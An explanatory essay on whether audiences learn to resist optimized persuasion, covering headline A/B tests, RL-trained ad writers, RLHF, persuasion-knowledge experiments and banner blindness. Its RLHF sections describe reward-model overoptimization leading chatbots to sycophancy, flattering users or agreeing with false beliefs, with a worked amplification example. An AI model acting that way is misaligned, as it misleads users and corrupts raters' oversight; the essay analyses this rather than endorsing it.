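# Do Audiences Learn to Resist Optimized Persuasion? Persuasion Knowledge, Banner Blindness, Clickbait Fatigue and Human Judges of AI

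## The argument that audiences learn

Optimized messaging means choosing or generating messages by repeatedly measuring how an audience responds and keeping whatever raises the response. Advertisers, political campaigns and news sites have worked this way for years, and the developers of AI chatbots train their models by a closely related method. The optimizer is whatever chooses the messages, such as a marketer comparing two versions of an email, a ranking algorithm on a social network, or the training process that adjusts an AI model. Critics worry that optimization produces messages that work whether or not they are true. A common reply is that people stop falling for a trick once they have met it often enough. This reply combines several claims about human nature, and some of them could be true while others are false.

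### From headline tests to chatbots

Suppose an editor at a news site writes two headlines for a story about school lunches, one plain ("District revises lunch menu") and one coy ("They changed one thing about lunch, and parents were stunned"). The site shows each to a random half of its visitors. If the coy one draws twice as many clicks, it goes on the front page, and the editor models the next story's headlines on it. After a few months, the site's headlines will share features such as a withheld fact. A recurring feature that raises response is a tactic, even if nobody planned it.

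Upworthy, a US site founded in 2012, largely chose its headlines by experiment. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) documents 32,487 of the site's experiments between January 2013 and April 2015, each comparing about five combinations of headline and image. Editors watched the clicks come in on a dashboard and stopped the test when they thought they had seen enough. They usually published the winner, but they could choose another version, or rewrite the headlines and test again if none satisfied them. The tests measured clicks, so they did not distinguish readers who felt cheated by the story from readers who were satisfied.

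Software can do most of the editor's work. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe training a language model at Meta to write ads. They gathered old ads that had run in several wordings but were otherwise identical, marked the wording with the higher click rate as preferred, and trained a second model on these pairs to score how well a text would perform. The language model then learned to write text that the second model scored highly. Advertisers still picked which suggestions to run. Jiang and colleagues treat each click, or failure to click, as a small piece of human feedback, and present their method as an extension of the one behind modern chatbots.

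That older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. As Lambert (2025) describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers first teach a language model to answer questions, since a raw model only continues whatever text it receives. They then show people, called raters, several answers to the same question and ask which they prefer. Most raters are crowdworkers, according to Lodoen and Orchard (2025) in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, though chatbot companies also ask ordinary users to pick between two answers. Nobody could pay people to judge every answer a model produces during training, so the developers train a reward model on the raters' choices. The reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a number, which is higher for the sort of answer raters preferred. Finally, the language model produces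 many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

RLHF is now one of several stages of training. For mathematics and code, developers also use rewards that a program can check, such as whether the code passes its tests. Human approval matters most where no such check exists, which includes much of what people ask chatbots about.

### The worry

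If a rater misses an error in a fluent, confident answer, that answer may well win the comparison, and the reward model will then score similar answers highly. Lambert treats the reward model's score as a stand-in for the real goal. Training on the score improves quality for a while, but past some point the score keeps rising while quality falls. His examples include long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Lodoen and Orchard go further and argue that RLHF makes chatbots more persuasive in general, because it trains them to sound like people.

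Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, express the worry mathematically. In the usual kind of reward model, the odds that raters prefer one answer to another equal e raised to the difference between the two answers' scores. Training pushes the language model towards high scores, while a penalty keeps it close to the original model. In the ideal case, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Here r is the answer's score and β measures how strongly training favours high scores. A bad behaviour therefore becomes more common exactly when the answers that show it have a higher average e^(βr) than the answers that don't.

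In a made-up case, a user holds a false belief that the model would agree with half the time before RLHF. Raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correcting one in 60 per cent of comparisons, or odds of 1.5 to 1. After training at strength β, the odds that the model agrees are 1.5^β to 1. At β = 1 the model agrees 60 per cent of the time, matching the raters. At β = 5 it agrees 88 per cent of the time, and at β = 10, 98 per cent. A mild preference among raters can therefore become near-certain agreement in the model. Conversely, if raters had grown wary of flattery and chose the agreeing answer in only 40 per cent of comparisons, training at β = 5 would cut agreement to about 12 per cent.

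### The hopeful reply

Optimists expect people to grow wary in this way over time. Doctorow (2018), in a magazine column called *Persuasion, Adaptation, and the Arms Race for Your Attention*, starts with the faded wall advertisements that told passers-by to use Pears soap. He reasons that the slogan must once have sold soap, until repetition and disappointment wore it out. He sees the same pattern in Farmville, a Facebook game that was briefly very popular, and in Upworthy's headlines, which were compelling at first and then annoying. He is arguing against the alarm over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that claimed its targeted Facebook advertising had delivered both the Brexit vote and the 2016 US presidential election. Doctorow doubts the claim and adds that even if it were true, there is no reason to think the technique would keep working. Two years later, in a podcast note of the same title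 introducing a reading of the column, Doctorow (2020) wrote that "a large slice of any population will eventually adapt to any stimulus".

Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, applies this argument to AI. He argues that language models persuade mainly by offering facts and arguments, which works because people give them the benefit of the doubt. He expects models that push falsehoods to lose that trust and, with it, their influence. He compares them to books, which anyone has been able to fill with lies for thousands of years without gaining the power to convince anybody of anything.

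Doctorow and Stafford reach the same conclusion by different arguments. In Doctorow's, a stimulus loses its effect through exposure, and honesty matters little (an honest slogan for good soap would presumably fade too). In Stafford's, models lose influence because they lie. That would be a better outcome, since truthful models would keep their influence, but it also requires the audience to find out that a model misled them. To do so, they need what researchers call ground-truth feedback, which is information received after a judgment about whether it was correct. A cook who follows a bad recipe gets this feedback by dinner time, but someone who asks a chatbot about the causes of a distant war may never get it.

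### Four premises

Spelled out, the reply rests on four premises:

1. **Recognition.** People come to recognise tactics that recur.
2. **Resistance.** A tactic has less effect on people once they recognise it.
3. **Selectivity.** The loss of effect falls more on misleading messages than on accurate ones.
4. **Pace.** All this happens faster than the optimizer finds replacements.

If all four hold, audience learning limits how far optimized messaging can mislead people. Any one of them can fail while the others hold, and how much that weakens the argument depends on which one fails.

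People can only become wary of a tactic they recognize, and an optimizer can use tactics that have no name. It can settle on a slightly warmer tone, or on putting doubtful claims in the middle of paragraphs, and readers may never notice the pattern. Repetition alone could still dull their response and give them some protection, but it would also dull their response to honest messages in the same style.

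People can recognize a trick and still fall for it, even though recognizing it feels like protection. A shopper can know that a shop chose a price of 9.99 because it looks lower than 10, and still feel that the item is cheap. But people who fail to resist a tactic they recognize can still complain, warn their friends or ask for regulation. Those actions would then limit persuasion, while the message itself would work as well as ever.

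Whether people end up better informed or merely harder to persuade depends on how selective their distrust is. Suppose they believe 80 of every 100 accurate messages and 60 of every 100 misleading ones, and after some bad experiences they believe 50 and 30. They now fall for half as many falsehoods, but they also reject 30 truths they would once have accepted, and they are no better at telling the two apart. Stafford considers a similar danger, that rival camps will invent so many facts that facts lose their value, and answers that trust may drop without reaching zero. That is a reasonable guess about how far trust will fall, but it leaves open whether people will distrust unreliable sources in particular or all sources.

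Unselective suspicion would be a worse problem for RLHF than for public life, where a general rise in distrust at least reduces the amount of persuasion. A standard reward model learns only from differences between answers, and raters comparing two answers still have to pick one. If they became equally suspicious of the flattering answer and the accurate one, their suspicion would cancel out of every comparison, and training would go on exactly as before.

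How well learning protects audiences also depends on how quickly new tactics appear. If a tactic works for eight weeks before people catch on, and the optimizer needs six months to find the next one, the public spends most of the year unaffected. If the optimizer needs only four weeks, some working tactic is always in circulation, even though each one stops working after eight. Doctorow largely accepts this. He describes predators and prey that keep reshaping each other, and he expects somebody to find new ways past people's defences. He adds that as players tired of Farmville, its maker Zynga lost the income it needed to pay people to look for the next weakness. On that account, audiences stay ahead because the search for new tactics is expensive, and automation could make it cheaper. Jiang and colleagues trained their ad-writing model in a single round on past data, and they suggest that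 repeated rounds would let such a system follow new trends and perhaps discover some by trying unfamiliar formats.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion applies to most people, not everyone. Doctorow gives the example of slot machines. Most people get bored of them, and the industry makes its money from the few who never do. The average effect of a persuasion technique can fall a long way while its effect on the most susceptible people stays the same. In AI training, it is the raters who have to adapt, and whether they do is a separate question from what the wider public learns.

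### Five things that pass for adaptation

Audience adaptation here means any lasting change in how people respond to a tactic because of their experience with it. Writers on the subject use the term more loosely. A falling response can have at least five explanations.

Habituation is a decline in attention or reaction that comes from repetition and involves no belief about anyone's motives. A commuter who passes the same soap advertisement every morning stops noticing it, without having concluded that the soap maker is dishonest. Much of what Doctorow describes is habituation. Banner blindness, the learned habit of not looking where web advertisements appear, is usually explained the same way.

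Discounting does involve a belief. A traveller reads "only two rooms left" on a booking site, remembers that the site showed the same warning last month and still had rooms a week later, and gives the warning little weight. The four premises describe this process, and it is the most likely to be selective, because a belief about who exaggerates can be right.

People can also stop using a channel. Someone sick of sales calls stops answering unknown numbers. This works against every phone sales tactic, including future ones, so it hardly matters how quickly callers invent them. But she also misses calls she needs, such as one from a clinic.

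Tools such as ad blockers reduce the number of advertisements a person sees, but may not make him less susceptible to them. On a borrowed computer, he may respond just as he did before. How well he is protected depends on the people who maintain the blocker. Platforms can also reduce exposure for all their users. Matias and colleagues record that Facebook announced in 2016 that it had changed its ranking to make headlines in Upworthy's style less visible, so Facebook may have caused some of the decline that Doctorow attributes to readers' growing resistance.

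The fifth explanation is that the persuasive effect fades, which isn't adaptation. A reader finishes an article on Monday convinced that her city should abolish a tax, and by the end of the month she has drifted back to her old opinion without learning anything about articles of that kind. Stafford expects the same drift after conversations with language models, because whatever first led a person to a belief is still there when the conversation ends. Showing the reader a similar article would distinguish fading from learning. If it moves her as far as the first one did, the earlier effect had worn off and she is no more resistant than when she started.

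## Persuasion knowledge: how people come to see a tactic as a tactic

A traveller who discounts the warning "only two rooms left" has formed a belief about why the booking site shows it. Consumer researchers call such beliefs persuasion knowledge, meaning whatever a person believes about who tries to influence them, how and why. The term comes from Friestad and Wright's *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994). They objected that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics and how to deal with them. Their model remains the usual starting point for explaining how people come to recognize a tactic and respond to it.

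### Agents, targets and coping

In the model, an agent tries to persuade a target, who decides how to respond. The target draws on three kinds of knowledge. Topic knowledge is about what is being offered, such as how a good winter coat is made. Agent knowledge is about the persuader, for instance that this shop's staff know their stock. Persuasion knowledge covers which tactics people use, how those tactics work on the mind, and which are fair. The agent also has topic and persuasion knowledge, but knows about the target rather than the agent.

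*The Washing Knowledge Model*, by Nielsen, Bellger and Siems, applies the persuasion knowledge model to companies that exaggerate their environmental or social virtues. It distinguishes the persuasion episode, which is the part the target can observe, from the persuasion attempt, which is the target's interpretation of what the persuader is trying to do. An attempt in this sense can span many messages. It depends on what the target believes, so a person can perceive an attempt where nobody is making one, or miss a real one. For example, a reader of an optimized headline observes only the headline, and would need some idea that the site tests its headlines to perceive the attempt behind it.

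Friestad and Wright call the target's response coping, a term that covers more than self-defence. Someone shopping for a coat wants a warm one at a sensible price and isn't trying to defeat the clerk. She may ignore the sales talk, bring a blunt friend, ask questions to test the clerk's knowledge, or follow the clerk's advice because it suits her. Chen Xing's *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)* lists further goals, such as forming a sound opinion of the seller or getting better at handling persuasion, and adds that experienced consumers may appreciate a skilful pitch. So a person can recognize a tactic and reasonably go along with it, which an experiment that counts only refusals will miss.

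According to the same notes, people learn about persuasion from their own experience, from watching others and from the surrounding culture, and they keep learning as adults when marketers introduce new tactics. Findings about which tactics work may therefore go out of date. Doctorow makes a similar point about soap slogans, but he explains it mostly by boredom, while Friestad and Wright explain it by a change in what people believe.

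### One compliment, heard twice

Nora tries on a jacket, and the clerk tells her it looks wonderful. She takes this as an opinion and weighs it using her topic knowledge (the jacket is well cut, if expensive) and her agent knowledge (the clerk sees people in jackets all day), then buys the jacket. A week later, a friend who once worked there tells her that the clerks earn commission on every sale and praise nearly everything. When Nora goes back for another jacket, she hears the same words in the same tone and recognizes them as a sales technique.

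Friestad and Wright call this a change of meaning, in which the target comes to see something she used to take at face value as a tactic. Nora may now ignore the compliment, trust the clerk less on other matters, or wonder about the jacket she bought last week.

After talking to her friend, she should give the compliment much less weight. Suppose half the jackets she tries on suit her. On her first visit, she assumed the clerk would praise 90 per cent of the jackets that suited her and 10 per cent of those that didn't. By Bayes' rule, the compliment should then have raised her estimate that the jacket suited her from 50 per cent to 90 per cent. She now thinks the clerk praises 90 per cent of the jackets that suit her and 80 per cent of the others, so the same compliment should raise her estimate to only about 53 per cent.

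But Nora has no reason to go below 50 per cent. A commission gives the clerk a reason to praise good and bad jackets alike, so the praise is poor evidence of whether the jacket suits her. If she puts the jacket back because the clerk praised it, the clerk is still influencing her, but in the opposite direction. Sensible discounting returns people to roughly the judgment they would have made without the tactic, and researchers can test whether they stop there by comparing them with a control group.

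### Producing a change of meaning in the laboratory

Williams, Fitzsimons and Block (2004), in *When Consumers Do Not Recognize "Benign" Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts*, studied survey questions, which hardly anyone regards as a persuasion tactic. Asking people whether they intend to do something can change whether they do it, which is called the mere-measurement effect. In an older study they describe, 4 per cent of a control group agreed to give three hours to the American Cancer Society, compared with 31 per cent of people whom the researcher had first asked to predict whether they would volunteer.

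In one of their experiments, 108 marketing students read a summary of research on either the mere-measurement effect or an unrelated topic. They all then read about Teach for America, a charitable programme that places graduates in schools. Some were asked how likely they were to join it after college. Finally, the students could leave an address if they wanted more information.

Of the 35 students in the control group, who had not answered the intention question, 4 left an address. Of the 35 who had answered it without knowing about the effect, 12 did, compared with 5 of the 38 who answered it after reading about the effect. The informed students' rate was therefore close to the control group's (13 per cent against 11), as sensible discounting would predict. They also rated the question as a much stronger attempt to persuade them, at 5.2 on a seven-point scale against 1.8.

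The result rests on a difference of seven people. The students had read about the effect only minutes before, so some may have held back because they could see what the researchers were testing. Somebody had also explained the tactic to them, much as Nora's friend did, which is the easiest way to learn about one. People who are hopeful about audiences usually assume that audiences work out a tactic by meeting it repeatedly, which this experiment doesn't test.

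Williams and colleagues also let people infer the motive for themselves. They asked students how likely they were to floss in the coming week, and a week later asked how often they had. Some students saw only the question, while others also saw a line beneath it naming the sponsor, either the American Dental Association or an invented trade group, the Association of Dental Products Manufacturers. A second experiment repeated this but distracted half the students by having them count their own blinks while they read and answered.

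| Who appeared to be asking | First experiment | Second experiment, full attention | Second experiment, counting blinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no flossing question) | 6.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| No sponsor named | 10.0 | 5.3 | 6.3 |
| American Dental Association | 8.3 | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| Dental products manufacturers | 1.8 | 1.9 | 4.9 |

*Average number of times students reported flossing in the week, from Williams and colleagues.*

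In the first experiment, students who saw the manufacturers' name reported flossing far less than students who had not been asked about flossing. They overcorrected, to the detriment of their teeth, since flossing is good for them whoever recommends it. The overcorrection may not be reliable, because in the second experiment the drop below the control group was small enough to be chance. A parallel question about fatty foods, sponsored by an invented fruit growers' association, left students close to the control group in both experiments. The exact sizes of these effects deserve little weight, because the figures are self-reported and the two control groups differ by more than a factor of two. In both experiments, though, a visible commercial motive cancelled the effect of the question.

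### Having the knowledge and using it

In the last column of the table, students who were busy counting blinks flossed more after the manufacturers' question, almost as if no sponsor had been named. They presumably knew as much about companies and their motives as their classmates did, but they didn't apply that knowledge.

In *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, Campbell and Kirmani (2000) proposed that whether people use persuasion knowledge depends on how easily an ulterior motive comes to mind (accessibility) and how much attention they can spare (cognitive capacity). Their experiments compared a salesperson's targets, who were busy taking part in the exchange, with observers, who only had to watch and judge. According to Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)*, Campbell and Kirmani varied accessibility by placing the flattery before or after the purchase. A compliment brings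 the sale to mind more readily before the purchase than after it, when its purpose is less obvious.

When the motive was obvious, both targets and observers used their persuasion knowledge and judged the salesperson less sincere. When it was less obvious, the observers remained suspicious, but the busy targets tended to believe the compliment and judged the salesperson more sincere than the observers did. This is because people quickly conclude that the salesperson is nice, and then correct that impression for what the salesperson stands to gain only if they have attention to spare.

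Unlike observers, targets receive the compliment themselves, and they may also believe it because they would like it to be true. Comparing the two roles therefore can't fully separate the effect of inattention from that of vanity. The blink-counting experiments separate them better, because everyone had the same role and only the distraction varied.

In another experiment, Williams and colleagues used the same distraction but watched what students did. They asked 191 students either an unrelated question or how likely they were to eat fatty foods, sometimes naming an organic growers' group as the sponsor. Ten minutes later, the students chose between rice cakes and chocolate chip cookies in what they thought was a taste test. Among undistracted students, 83 per cent of those asked the unrelated question took cookies, compared with 37 per cent of those asked the food question with no sponsor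 and 78 per cent of those who saw the growers' name. Among distracted students who saw the growers' name, 40 per cent took cookies.

Distracted people seem able to notice who is speaking without drawing the conclusion. In a pretest with 28 people, distraction made no detectable difference to how many remembered the sponsor's name (29 per cent with full attention, 33 per cent without), though a modest difference could go undetected in so small a group. A reaction-time test supports this reading. Undistracted students who had seen the sponsor's name were quicker than the others to classify words such as "manipulate" and "coerce", which suggests they were already thinking about manipulation.

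According to Chen Xing's summary, Campbell and Kirmani's later experiments found that the kind of knowledge matters too. Busy targets became more suspicious of the salesperson when an unrelated task had brought persuasion motives to mind, but not when it had brought only tactics to mind. Nora could know that compliments help to sell jackets and still not apply the thought to this clerk until she remembers the commission.

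Persuasion knowledge may not protect people from optimized messages, because people often read them while doing something else and the motive can be hard to find. If an editor sincerely likes the coy headline that won the test, a reader who looks for a schemer won't find one. Similarly, a chatbot may flatter its users because raters mildly preferred flattering answers, though no one at the company intended this. The company does profit when people enjoy using its product, but that motive is more remote than a sales clerk's commission.

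### Tactics that people trust

So far in this section, persuasion knowledge has meant suspicion, and for a long time most researchers treated the two as inseparable. Isaac and Grayson argue in *Beyond Skepticism* that the original model never implied this. People also learn which tactics are good signs, and in the paper's four studies, using persuasion knowledge could make a message more credible.

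They first surveyed more than 400 consumers about 20 advertising and sales tactics in two online surveys, according to Kellogg Insight's *How to Make Ads That Even Savvy Customers Trust* (2017), an account from Grayson's university. Respondents trusted promises to match a competitor's price or refund an unhappy buyer, but distrusted "limited time" offers and advertisements that compare a product to something unrelated, such as a precious jewel.

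An experiment then showed people an advertisement for headphones. Some participants first considered why a company might choose that style of advertising, and the others thought about what they wanted from headphones. When the advertisement quoted good reviews from industry experts, participants who had considered the tactic liked the advertisement more than the others did. When it used testimonials from paid actors, considering the tactic did not make participants like it more.

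The arithmetic of Nora's jacket shows how this can be reasonable. A seller of bad headphones would lose money by offering full refunds, so he is less likely to offer them than a seller of good ones, which makes the offer evidence of quality. An announcement that a sale ends on Sunday is weaker evidence because any seller can make it. Grayson gives a related explanation, that people may trust price matching because it is easier to check than, say, whether a celebrity really drinks the coffee in the advertisement.

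People who can tell good tactics from bad ones might mainly resist misleading messages, but the experiment did not test this. It measured how favourably people viewed an advertisement for headphones, not whether the headphones were any good. A tactic is also only a rough guide to whether a message is misleading. Some limited-time offers do end on the stated day, and an advertiser can quote the only favourable sentence from a scathing review.

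Isaac and Grayson's *Priming Skepticism* (2020) also casts some doubt on earlier experiments. Researchers often get participants to use their persuasion knowledge by reminding them that marketers try to manipulate them. In three experiments with more than 2,500 participants, the paper compared these one-sided prompts with balanced ones that mentioned good motives as well as bad, and found that the two could produce different levels of scepticism. Some of the suspicion reported in the literature may therefore come from the prompt. The same may be true of sponsorship labels, which make people's attitudes to a brand less favourable, according to *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* by Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues.

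### Whether a false belief counts

Persuasion knowledge can include false beliefs, so "persuasion beliefs" would have been a more accurate name. If Nora believes that a shop pipes in the smell of leather to make her spend more, that belief is part of her persuasion knowledge whether or not the shop does it, and it will affect how she behaves there. The distinction between knowledge and belief hardly matters for predicting what shoppers do, but it matters a great deal for judging whether audience learning protects people, because someone with many confident but mistaken beliefs about persuasion would count as highly knowledgeable.

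Main (2004), in *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions*, looked for mistakes of this sort. In her first study, people reading written scenarios made a fair allowance for the salesperson's motive when the flattery came before a purchase. They allowed for it too much when the flattery came afterward, and reacted more negatively than Main thought the situation warranted. In a field experiment with real shoppers, the timing mattered less, and people responded simply to whether the clerk had flattered them. In another field experiment, people reacted only slightly better when the flattery followed a negative remark, which might have been expected to make the clerk seem more honest.

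Main later published the work with Darren Dahl and Peter Darke. *Suspicious minds* (Ray, 2007), a university news story about the published version, describes 102 people buying sunglasses at a kiosk. The clerk flattered each buyer before or after the purchase, or only chatted. The buyers then rated how trustworthy the clerk was. In Darke's interpretation, suspicion has become the consumer's default and "we are programmed to assume the worst".

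Campbell and Kirmani found that busy targets tended to accept a compliment that came after the purchase, while Main found that flattery made shoppers more suspicious. Both findings can be true, because Campbell and Kirmani compared targets with observers, and Main compared flattered shoppers with unflattered ones. A buyer may be less suspicious than a bystander and still more suspicious than she would have been without the compliment. The results do conflict on timing, which made a clear difference to Campbell and Kirmani's targets and little to Main's shoppers. Perhaps people who have dealt with many salespeople become suspicious automatically, even when they are distracted. This habit would protect them from insincere clerks but also make them misjudge sincere ones.

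It is also hard to say how much suspicion is warranted. Main treats flattery after a sale as having no ulterior motive, or at least much less of one. But a clerk might flatter a customer who has already paid so that she comes back, or so that she doesn't return the sunglasses. A researcher can't call the shopper's suspicion an error without knowing the clerk's motives. The problem is worse with a chatbot, where a person has to decide whether a false answer came from an ordinary mistake or from something that pushes its answers in one direction.

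Some questionnaires on persuasion knowledge ask people how good they are at seeing through sales tricks, which measures confidence as much as skill. A better test would be to show people a mix of sales pitches that researchers have already classified as honest or manipulative, and count how often they can tell the two apart.

### What thirty years of studies have measured

*Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (Eisend and Tarrahi, 2021) is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. Most of these results show that persuasion knowledge leads people to cope more actively and to think less well of what marketers do, but the paper also reports that the findings vary considerably. The experiments above suggest that they vary because the same knowledge can do nothing in a distracted person, cancel a tactic's effect in an attentive one, and raise trust when the tactic is a good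 sign. The average effect therefore gives little guidance about any particular message.

The studies also use "persuasion knowledge" to mean different things. Nielsen and colleagues, drawing on an earlier review of how researchers measure it, report that the field has no standard measure and relies most often on experiments. Some measures are dispositional and assess a person's general understanding of persuasion, built up over a lifetime, while others are situational and assess whether a particular message has just made the person think about persuasion. An experimenter can quickly produce situational knowledge by naming a sponsor, but audience adaptation has more to do with dispositional knowledge.

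In *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, Isaac and Calder (2025) argue that researchers have demonstrated many effects, especially for traditional advertising, and now need better theory to explain them. They suggest borrowing from dual-process theories, which separate quick, automatic thinking from slower deliberation. They also want the field to study content marketing, where a company publishes something useful or entertaining, such as a stock cube maker's recipe site. The original model requires people to recognize that someone is trying to persuade them, which readers of the recipes may never do. According to Nielsen and colleagues, Isaac and Calder argue that such readers may still react through loose associations or general beliefs about how the media work.

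Researchers have seldom measured learning over months. Most studies cover a single encounter with a tactic, often in one sitting. Even in the flossing experiments, which lasted a week, researchers asked each student the question only once and then measured what the student did that week. Such studies can show what happens when people hold a belief about a tactic, but not how many encounters it takes to form the belief, whether most people ever form it without help, or whether it lasts a few months without reminders.

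A slow but fairly simple study could answer these questions. Every week for six months, a shop could send countdown offers to one random group of its customers and plain offers to another. If the first group's response fell, the researchers would ask the customers what they believed about countdowns, then test how both groups responded to countdowns from a different shop. A drop in response that came with a new belief and carried over to the second shop would be good evidence that repeated exposure had taught people something about the tactic.

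Evidence about large-scale exposure is so far indirect. In *How Marketer Actions Influence Persuasion Knowledge*, Eisend and Tarrahi (2022) combined 162 data sets from 140 papers and related the level of persuasion knowledge in them to advertising spending. Persuasion knowledge rose with spending, as one would expect if people learn from practice, but began to fall past a certain level of spending.

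People surrounded by advertising may stop paying attention to it and so stop learning, or heavy spending may pay for tactics that are harder to spot. Either explanation would count against the idea that more exposure always makes an audience wiser. But a comparison across data sets doesn't track the same people over time, and places or periods with heavy advertising probably differ from others in many ways besides how much practice people get.

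## Banner blindness: learning not to look

People can only discount a sales pitch they have taken in. Readers miss much web advertising because of banner blindness, the habit of not looking where advertisements appear. Someone who skips the banner at the top of a news page forms no opinion of the loan it advertises, and misses a good offer as well as a fraudulent one.

Evidence about learning over time is much better for banner blindness than for persuasion knowledge. Companies that sell advertising have run randomized experiments on millions of people for months, because their income depends on whether people learn to ignore ads.

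### Overlooking the obvious

Benway, then at Rice University, named banner blindness in 1998, in work published partly with David Lane. Web designers were turning important links into large, colourful banners so that visitors would notice them. When Benway asked people to find specific items, their habit of ignoring anything that looked like an advertisement often made them overlook the banners that linked to those items. They missed banners near the top of the page, far from the other links, more often than banners lower down.

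People can also overlook plain text. *The Pervasiveness of Text Advertising Blindness* traces this habit to people's expectations about where each kind of information will appear on a page. In an eye-tracking study, *Text Advertising Blindness*, users missed information in text advertisements on the right of the page more often than in those at the top, whereas Benway's searchers did worst at the top. The studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but the contrast suggests that people learn which parts of a page to ignore, and that these parts vary with the kind of page.

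A phone screen is too small for a reader to ignore one region of it. Schmidt and Maier (2022), in *Interactive Ad Avoidance on Mobile Phones*, argue that phone users scroll ads out of the way. They had 37 people wear eye-tracking glasses while reading four news articles on a phone, with ads between the paragraphs. The readers looked mostly at the upper-middle part of the screen, while the ads were at the very top or bottom of it most of the time. Schmidt and Maier infer that readers glance at each new item as it comes up from below and, if it is an ad, scroll it to the top edge while they read the text beneath it.

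Another experiment logged what was on screen for 288 people using phones or computers. Schmidt and Maier estimate that readers actively avoided 46 per cent of the mobile ads in the eye-tracking study and 43 per cent in the later one. They counted an ad as avoided if it spent more time near the edges of the screen than in the central 60 per cent.

That measures where the ads were more than what readers intended. An ad between two paragraphs may end up at the edge because the reader wants to read the paragraphs. An ordinary photograph in the same spot might end up there too, but Schmidt and Maier did not test one. Readers also remembered some of the ads. In the later experiment, phone users could name 21 per cent of them unprompted and recognized 61 per cent from a list. Computer users named 28 per cent and recognized 67 per cent. A glance long enough to identify something as an ad can evidently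 leave a memory of it.

### Why an ordinary test misses the learning

Eye tracking can show that people have a habit of not looking at ads, but not how they learned it. Google's search advertising group studied the learning by asking whether the ads people see now change how willing they are to click on ads later. The group calls a fall in that willingness "ads blindness" and a rise "ads sightedness." This blindness is broader than Benway's because it is measured by clicks, so it would include someone who reads every ad but believes none of them.

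Internet companies usually compare two versions of a page with an A/B test, which shows each version to a random group of users. Suppose A is the present search page and B has more ads. People who see B will click differently because the page is different, and after a few weeks they may also have changed their habits. The test measures the two effects together. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that a longer test doesn't separate them, because the direct effect of the page shifts with the season and with other changes to Google's systems. Those shifts can easily be larger than the effect of changed habits. The team tried to correct for them with statistical models and found it practically impossible.

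Hohnhold and colleagues solved the problem by adding a stage they call the post-period. After one group has used version B for a few months, Google gives both groups version A. Everyone now sees the same kind of page, and the season and the software affect both groups equally. If the former B group still clicks less, the reason must be what it saw during those months. The researchers also compare the groups on identical pages before the test starts, to check that the random assignment worked.

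A post-period can measure users' learning only after the test ends. To track it during the test, Google runs a second experiment. Each day it draws a new random set of users from a large pool that otherwise sees A, and shows them B for that day only. It then compares them with users who have seen B since the test began. Both groups see B that day, but only the long-term group is used to it, so the difference between them shows how much that group has learned so far.

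Google identifies users in these experiments by cookies, small files that let a website recognize a returning browser. People who delete their cookies drop out of the long-running group, so the results could reflect something peculiar to people who keep them. Hohnhold and colleagues think this is unlikely because the quality of the ads predicted the size and direction of the change, and there is no obvious reason it would if cookie deletion were the cause.

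### The learning curve

Hohnhold and colleagues plotted the results for ten changes to the number of ads or the way Google ranked them. In each case, people's average willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. Exponential curves fitted reasonably well, and the same learning rate served for all ten. A curve of this kind has the formula

L(t) = L∞ × (1 − e^(−kt))

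where L(t) is the percentage change in willingness to click after t days, L∞ is the change once people have fully adjusted, and k is the learning rate. With a made-up rate of 0.02 per day, people are halfway to the new level after about 35 days.

Suppose Google tests two pages. The first has more ads, of lower quality, which raises revenue by 8 per cent on the first day but will eventually make people 10 per cent less willing to click. The second has fewer and better ads, which lowers revenue by 4 per cent on the first day but will eventually make people 6 per cent more willing to click.

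| Days of exposure | More ads: learning | More ads: revenue | Fewer ads: learning | Fewer ads: revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +8.0% | 0 | −4.0% |
| 14 | −2.4% | +5.4% | +1.5% | −2.6% |
| 30 | −4.5% | +3.1% | +2.7% | −1.4% |
| 90 | −8.3% | −1.0% | +5.0% | +0.8% |
| Fully adjusted | −10.0% | −2.8% | +6.0% | +1.8% |

*Invented figures. Revenue is relative to the present page, and changes only through the first-day effect and the learning.*

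A manager who stopped both tests after two weeks would wrongly choose the page with more ads, because the extra ads start to lose money after about 68 days.

The common rate makes forecasting easier. At 0.02 per day, people have made 45 per cent of the eventual change by day 30, so a researcher who measures a drop of 4.5 per cent then can expect an eventual drop of about 10 per cent. Google's team also built models that predict the final change from early measures of ad quality. They had little data, since each data point was a study that usually took about three months. The models cover changes to which ads appear and how many. Changes to page design proved much harder to predict.

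### Learning to look again

Sightedness is hard to explain as habituation, because repetition can dull a response but can't make people keener on search ads than they were before. The team's conference paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), reports that blindness and sightedness both depend on the quality of the ads people have already seen or clicked, judged by the ad's relevance and the quality of the page it links to. People seem to form an expectation of what an ad will be worth and adjust it up or down.

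Users can learn whether search ads are worth clicking because the ads give quick feedback. Someone who searches for a plumber, clicks an ad and lands on a page of unrelated links knows within seconds that the click wasted her time. She is then less likely to click the next ad, even if it is from an excellent plumber. The public's average willingness to click therefore follows the average quality of ads, and good and bad advertisers gain or lose clicks together. This learning is only weakly selective. Google gains by showing better ads, but a user who has stopped looking can't tell a good ad from a bad one.

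Hohnhold and colleagues measured learning in groups, so different kinds of individual change could have produced the same curve. Everyone might click a little less each week until they were all down by 10 per cent. Alternatively, nine people in ten might stay as easy to reach as ever, while the tenth gives up on ads altogether. If about 2 per cent of the people who are going to give up do so each day, the average falls along the same smooth curve.

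### Half the ads on phones

Google found strong learning effects on smartphones and cut the number of ads in its mobile search results by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that both users and the business benefited.

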